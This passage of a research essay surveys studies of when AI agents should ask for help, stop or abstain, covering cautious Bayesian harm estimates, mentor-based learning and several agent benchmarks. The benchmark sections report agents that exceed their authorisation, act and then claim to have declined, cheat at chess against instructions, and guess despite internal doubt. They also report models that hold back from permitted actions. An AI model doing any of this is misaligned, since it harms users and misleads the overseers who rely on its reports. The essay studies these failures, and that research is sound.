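But the evidence covers only scenarios like the practice ones. If the owner moves the robot from a kitchen to a chemistry laboratory, the model may assign 95 per cent confidence to a dangerous step. KnowNo would then keep only that option and let the robot act without asking for help. The guarantee no longer applies in unfamiliar settings, where detecting a system's limits matters most.

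Even inside the domain, the guarantee is an average, so a robot can meet it and still fail every time in a rare kind of scenario. Waymo's average crash rate could hide a rare danger in the same way.

Watching a system in familiar conditions may not reveal what it will do in new ones either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has correctly learned the effects of two treatments. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two different internal models of the disease would fit everything the doctors have observed but lead the AI to prefer opposite treatments for the new patients. The doctors can work out only that the AI's preference for the second treatment, on a scale from −1 to 1, lies between −0.4 and 0.8. In other cases, observers can prove that the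 AI will avoid a particular choice, especially if the new condition was already common in the original setting.

### Using the most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues looked for a way to judge whether an action is too dangerous without knowing which theory of the world is true. They compared the problem to a committee of wise people in which one member has the right theory, but nobody knows who. That member may be outvoted, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the danger is always at least as high as that of the member who is right. Since some theories are much less plausible than others, they weighted each one by its probability given the evidence.

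Suppose there are three theories about a proposed action.

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |

Averaging over the theories gives a 5.2 per cent chance of harm, so a system that tolerated 10 per cent would allow the action. The cautious rule picks theory C, which has the largest product, and uses its estimate of 40 per cent, so the system would refuse.

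Bengio and colleagues proved that, after enough observations, the estimate from this rule is at least as high as the true chance of harm. The observations must be independent and come from an unchanging source, and the true theory must have started with a probability above zero. The proof doesn't give the number of observations needed.

If conditions change over time, the system can instead take the highest estimate from a set of plausible theories. A theory stays in the set if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The highest estimate in the set is then at least as high as the true chance of harm at every step, with probability 1 − δ or more, provided that

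α < δ × (the starting probability of the true theory).

If the true theory started with a probability of 20 per cent and the designer wants the bound to hold with 90 per cent probability, α must be below 0.02. The lower the true theory's starting probability, the more theories the system must keep, and the more likely one of them is to block a harmless action.

They tried both rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten options, which exploded if a reward was too high. With a small α, the system refused almost every option, so it rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With a large α, explosions were frequent. With values in between, the rule did about as well as simple averaging. The true theory was on the system's list in every run, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is missing.

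Bengio and colleagues described that case with a coin. Suppose a system considers two theories equally likely, that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time. It gives no probability to the coin being fair. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 12 more heads than tails, which is an ordinary result in 150 tosses, the system is more than 99 per cent sure of the first theory, which is false. Later it will be just as sure of the second, which is also false, and it will keep switching between them forever.

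Comparing the number of heads with each theory's prediction would expose the mistake in this case. In 10,000 tosses, the first theory predicts about 6,000 heads and the second about 4,000, with a typical variation of about 50 either way. A result near 5,000 is almost impossible under either theory. A system can discover that its list is incomplete by comparing each theory with the data as well as with the other theories. But this requires many observations that the theories predict wrongly. If the missing possibility is an event that has never happened, the theories may fit the data perfectly until it happens.

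Records of harm may also be misleading. A system may have one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when somebody records it. Their predictions match while the records are accurate, so evidence cannot distinguish the theories until the recording fails. A sufficiently cautious system would keep both, and if tampering with the records counted as harm under one of them, the system could refuse the first attempt to tamper.

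### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

These Bayesian methods need a list that includes the true theory or a good approximation to it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of theories with a mentor. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Some mistakes are catastrophic, which here means irreparable.

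Most theories of learning by trial and error assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, so they require only that its average loss shrink towards zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does well by that standard, but not if a single mistake can be fatal. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiplied the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If an agent is 99.9 per cent safe at every step, it has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. They measured its regret as

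(the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout) − (the agent's chance).

They first show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough. One way to make this precise is to require that the agent know what kinds of rule the mentor might follow, and that there be a limit on how many mistakes an opponent could force it to make while learning which rule it is. (A weaker condition on the rules is enough if the opponent cannot choose each situation exactly.) The agent must also be able to apply the mentor's answers to similar situations. If *x* is the new situation and *x*′ an earlier one, using the mentor's answer from *x*′ may change the chance of avoiding catastrophe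 by at most

*L* × (the distance between *x* and *x*′),

where *L* is a constant. For a robot vehicle passing a parked van, *L* might be 0.01 per metre. If the gap is 10 cm narrower than one where the mentor drove past, doing the same again adds at most one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe.

Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues gave an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero as the number of steps grows. In a 2025 follow-up, Plaut, Russell and others extended the approach to agents that must also earn rewards in environments where some actions are irreversible.

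Much depends on the assumption about similar situations, and it can easily fail. Two emails may differ by one digit in a bank account number, so that paying one settles a bill and paying the other sends money to a thief. If the agent's measure of distance puts these emails close together, the agent will apply the mentor's approval of the first to the second. The agent doesn't need a list of outcomes, but someone has to make sure that its measure separates situations that need different treatment.

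In an earlier model, the advisor needs less skill but the agent needs a list again. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, considered an agent that can see its rewards and can hand any action over to an advisor. The advisor must never do permanent damage, and must have at least a small chance of choosing a nearly optimal action each time. The agent starts with a list of possible environments that includes the real one. If γ is the weight it gives each step relative to the one before, its shortfall from the best possible result is at most proportional to

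(1 − γ)^(1/4).

An agent with a γ of 0.9999 looks about 10,000 steps ahead. If it looks 100 million steps ahead, this bound becomes ten times smaller. Kosoy also allowed for "corrupt" states, in which neither the advice nor the rewards are reliable, as long as the advisor never leads the agent into one.

Kosoy acknowledged that these demands are unrealistic for human advisors. They also make the model unsuitable for studying how AI might prevent catastrophes, because they assume that the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe. The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' model may be fallible, but the agent's regret measures only how much worse the agent does than the mentor. A mentor who had never heard of the Onion Futures Act might have approved the shop's contract, and an agent that signed it on that advice would have had zero regret.

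## Whether AI agents stop and ask

Even a mentor who knew about the Onion Futures Act couldn't have stopped the shop's contract unless the agent had asked. In 2026, several research groups tested whether AI agents ask when they reach the limit of what a user has permitted. Others have tried to train agents to do this better.

### Judging whether to ask

Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up the generated files in a Downloads folder. The agent could move a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Permanent deletion is harder to justify without asking.

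This example comes from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), which contains 156 short scenarios. In each one, the model reads the user's request, some background, and one possible next action, then chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs designed to differ in only one feature. Pochampally ran each scenario five times on each of ten models and compared their choices with the majority view of three computer-science students.

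The models agreed with the students in 51 to 73 per cent of scenarios. To help interpret these scores, Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule. It asks for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases suggesting that something is missing, asks for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. This rule agreed with the students in 69 per cent of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded in the intended direction in 22 to 34.

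Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so it would probably do worse on new ones. It still shows that a system can score well while ignoring most of what should affect the decision. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that agreed with the students most often, didn't respond to higher stakes in any of the 12 pairs that tested for this.

Some features affected the models much more than others.

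| Difference within the pair | Change in how often models acted |
|---|---|
| The user had not asked for the action | Down 78 to 100 points |
| The action could not be undone | Down 17 to 63 points |
| A mistake would cost more | Down 0 to 65 points |
| Other people would see the result | Between down 17 and up 2 points |

The figures for reversibility and stakes are rough because 13 of those 24 pairs also differed in some other way. The models were stricter than the students about actions nobody had requested. Without a request, the students' votes for acting fell only from 81 to 53 per cent.

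Three students are a small panel, and they often disagreed. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and had no majority on seven. On whether to act at all, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A model may therefore have scored low by differing from them on questions where reasonable people differ. The comparisons within pairs avoid this weakness because they don't use the students' answers.

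The wording of the question also mattered. Pochampally presented 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent ways, for example by changing the order of the options. Across these versions, the share of cases in which the model chose to act varied by only 4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

### Acting without asking

In these tests, the models only judged an action that someone else had proposed. Pochampally then turned the same 48 scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with simulated tools, and always gave them a way to ask the user. Every model asked less often than it had chosen to when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgements, but asked in only 4.2 per cent of the tasks.

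The experiment doesn't identify the cause, because several things changed at once. The models no longer saw a proposed action, their instructions didn't mention permission, and they had to write their own commands. Some may have found another action that needed no approval, although the models used the proposed tool in 60 to 84 per cent of tasks. Whatever the cause, an agent's answer about what it would do is a poor guide to how often it will check with its user.

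The models did much better with written rules. Pochampally tested three of them on cases where a stated policy determined whether to act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the act and ask cases, was between 97.3 and 100 per cent, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. They also made the right decision at all 17 points tested in simulated retail tasks, where they had working tools.

So an agent may respect a stated boundary and still fail to infer an unstated one. This supports the idea of a delegation envelope, but the organisation then has to think of everything that needs a rule.

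Agents don't always follow explicit instructions either. In the CheatBench chess games, Gemini 3.8 Flash usually cheated even after researchers told it to do its own work. Cheating helped it win, whereas Pochampally's policy cases mainly tested whether a model could work out what a rule required. The high scores are good evidence that models understand clear rules, but weaker evidence that they will obey a rule that makes their task harder.

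### Going beyond the request

Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, 2026) collected 44 real cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised, and developed them into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code there from the user's account.

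Zhang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of four models, three kinds of supporting software and two levels of reasoning effort, in 6,864 runs. The agents could always finish the task without exceeding their authority, but no software stopped them from exceeding it, and they did so in 19.2 per cent of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5 per cent, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6 per cent, for GLM 5.3, both with the same supporting software and high reasoning effort.

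The tasks came from known failures, so these percentages do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. They may be too low even for these tasks, because the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had specified in advance.

More reasoning effort made almost no difference. In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs where doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8 per cent where it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. In another set of matched tasks, they overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of a job (23.5 per cent) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 per cent). Defending agents against attackers would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

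Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8 per cent of runs. They overstepped in 14.0 per cent of those runs and 21.6 per cent of the others. Asking may have prevented some violations, or some boundaries may have been easier to notice, leading agents both to ask and to stay within them. The user was a language model that rejected every unauthorised proposal, whereas a busy person might have approved some.

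### Stopping when something is wrong

An agent may have permission to do a task and then discover that it can't do the task properly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop in this situation, using 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had one version with no problems and one with a single problem, such as a missing tool or two records that contradicted each other. To pass, an agent had to complete the first version and decline or ask for clarification in the second, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

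Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, passed 59.5 per cent of the pairs. On average, the models were right in 80.6 per cent of cases where they should have acted and 59.1 per cent of cases where they should have stopped. They were no better at stopping when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report.

Seven models raised a problem too late, cancelling a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. In 2.6 per cent of the runs where they should have stopped, agents took the action and then told the user they had declined to. When a problem emerged only during the task, 74 per cent of the failures came after the agent had seen the evidence. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only an external limit stopped them, because the simulated account held too little money.

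Newer models may be better at stopping, but getting better at completing tasks doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues compared successive models from four families. Claude and Gemini models improved at stopping by 13 and 22 points respectively, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at stopping.

### How often agents pause in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzes 500,000 sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

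In 35 per cent of these pauses the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in 21 per cent it asked for test results or other diagnostic information. It asked for approval or confirmation before an action in only 11 per cent, perhaps partly because Claude Code's default settings already require users to approve each action.

New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose over a similar range of experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Experienced users therefore seem to rely more on noticing trouble as it happens, which works poorly for irreversible actions. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool uses by customers' agents, only an estimated 0.8 per cent were irreversible.

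Anthropic cautioned that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself classified the data, which cover one company's models up to early 2026. Claude stops to ask more often on complex tasks, which is evidence that it responds to difficulty, but some difficult tasks are safe, and even a simple action like sending an email can cross a boundary.

### When training discourages "I don't know"

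Rewarding a model only for correct answers encourages it to guess rather than say it doesn't know, because a guess is sometimes right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

Two models trained for reasoning were on average 24 per cent worse at abstaining than the versions they had started from, even in mathematics and science. Giving them more time to reason generally made their answers more accurate but did not make them better at abstaining. They often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution without saying so.

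Telling the models in the prompt when not to answer helped. But the comparison covered only two models, both now old, so it is weak evidence about current ones. It also tested question answering, where the worst result is a wrong answer.

Training can reverse the effect, as Shi, Zhao and Song found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). They trained four small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and, in one version, replaced a tenth of the problems with ones that another model had made unanswerable by removing or blurring essential information. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else.

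Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 8 per cent of the unanswerable problems in a separate mathematics test after ordinary training, and 85 per cent after the mixed training. The skill also seemed to carry over to factual questions with no known answer, where the rate rose from 9 to 99 per cent. But accuracy on problems it should have solved fell somewhat, from 90 to 85 per cent on school mathematics and from 57 to 50 per cent on a set of competition problems. A smaller model learned much less, declining only 4 per cent of the unanswerable problems in the separate test.

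The result for factual questions is less impressive than it looks. All the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical, so Shi and colleagues didn't measure whether the model had also begun to decline factual questions it could answer.

### Training agents to ask useful questions

An agent that stops should also know what to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each given three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two conflicting requirements. Most gaps appear only after the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the information, but only 39 per cent when it had to find the gaps and ask about them. That 39 per cent was the best result of the four models tested.

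They scored questions by combining two measures: precision, the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about. The score is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of five gaps has a recall of 80 per cent. If only four of its questions were relevant, its precision is 8 per cent and its score is about 15 per cent, so it can't score well by asking about everything.

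Trinh and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 120 tasks. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. It became better at asking questions and at completing new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, but by less than training in the same field did.

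The researchers concluded that the model had learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve. The transfer between fields supports this, but the model may simply have learned to expect and search for certain gaps, because every task in both fields contained several gaps of the same three types. A stronger test would include many tasks with nothing missing. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also describes training smaller models to ask for clarification, but again with question-answering tasks that researchers had assembled for that purpose.

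Anthropic trains Claude in a similar way. According to *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), its researchers construct ambiguous situations and reinforce pausing over making an assumption. The company cites Claude Code's more frequent pauses on complex tasks as a sign of the training's effect, but does not compare Claude with a model that had not received it.

### Asking an expert in unfamiliar surroundings

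An agent is least likely to ask about something its training gave it no reason to notice. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and kept going right. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

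The agent could ask an expert for help. The expert was another program, trained on levels with the coin in different places. With one group of methods, the agent asked when it was unsure of its next move. This improved its results, but it usually asked when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked better. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual scene worked only about as well as asking at random.

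To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the altered levels themselves to decide when to ask. The program that was given the screen image asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that was given only the agent's internal representation of the game asked less often when the coin was present than when it was absent, and tended to ask near ledges. This suggests that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. In the economists' terms, the agent was unaware of the coin, so measuring its uncertainty could not reveal the problem.

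A larger study had similar results. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), Danesh, Trinh and colleagues compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask an expert for help, in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agents had never worked with an expert before the test. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random at a well-chosen rate was among the strongest methods.

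In one method, they prepared for unfamiliar conditions by training a weaker version of the agent, having the full version act as the expert, and using the pair to choose a rule for when to ask. This usually chose well among the available rules, but the rules were too simple. In 10 of the 19 environments, a program trained on the test conditions did substantially better. In *When to ASK* (2026), the help comes instead from a language model, which a game-playing agent consults when it meets an unfamiliar state.

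These results are less encouraging than those from the programming tasks, probably because the transfer was harder. Programming and database work had the same types of gap, but the CoinRun agent had to notice a kind of change it had never needed to notice.

### The cost of asking too often

An agent could avoid most of these failures by asking about everything, but then it would be of little use. Models already ask or refuse when they don't need to. In DelegationBench, they held back in 19 to 29 per cent of the cases where most of the students would have acted.

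Asking too many questions can also make an agent less safe because, as Anthropic acknowledged, users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. Suppose an agent plans 100 actions, one of which is a serious mistake. If it asks about all 100, its user may become careless and catch the mistake only half the time. Suppose another agent asks about only five of them, with an 80 per cent chance of including the mistake. If its user reads five requests carefully enough to catch 95 per cent of mistakes, the chance of stopping this one is 76 per cent, so the second agent is safer even though it sometimes fails to ask about the mistake.

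Claude Code's Plan Mode reduces the number of requests by showing the user a whole plan to edit and approve before work begins. This helps with problems that are visible in the plan, but it would not help with those that emerge during the task unless the agent also stops when it meets one.

How often an agent should ask depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much of the expert's time each question takes. Danesh and colleagues therefore penalized agents for using expert help and compared them at several penalty levels. Most tests of asking use a fixed penalty or none, so they cannot identify an agent that asks too much about thumbnails and too little about bank transfers.

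### An experiment on recognising open domains

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained agents to recognise an open domain. The existing experiments train them to notice a missing fact, a contradiction or an unfamiliar scene. In an open domain, the instructions can be complete and the scene familiar, yet something nobody listed can happen and matter. Most agents trained by reinforcement learning are also tested in conditions much like their training, as *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out, so their results are little evidence of how they would perform in new domains.

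Researchers could test this with pairs of tasks that have the same instructions, tools and list of outcomes. In the closed version of the flight-rebooking task, the list is complete: the agent books a suitable flight, wastes up to $200, or books nothing. In the open version, a new flight could also cause the traveller to overstay a visa. That outcome isn't on the list, but the agent could discover it by reading the traveller's documents. Researchers would reward the agent for acting alone in the closed version and for asking in the open one, and would deduct a small amount from the reward for every question.

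To separate openness from unfamiliarity, some closed tasks would also have to take place in settings the agent has never seen, and some open tasks in settings it knows well. An agent that had only learned to ask whenever something looked new would fail both kinds.

The final test should use fields of work and kinds of unlisted outcome that were not in the agent's training. If training covered visas and privacy, for instance, the test might cover fire hazards and broken contracts. Researchers should measure what the agent does with real tools, not what it recommends. They should compare it with a keyword rule, an agent trained only to notice missing facts, and an agent that asks just as often but at random. If it did no better than the agent that asks at random, it would not have learned to recognise open domains.

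Success would be harder to interpret. To score the test, the researchers would need to know which outcomes were missing from the agent's list, which would limit the test to outcomes they had thought of themselves. An agent that recognised all of these might still miss one that nobody had thought of.
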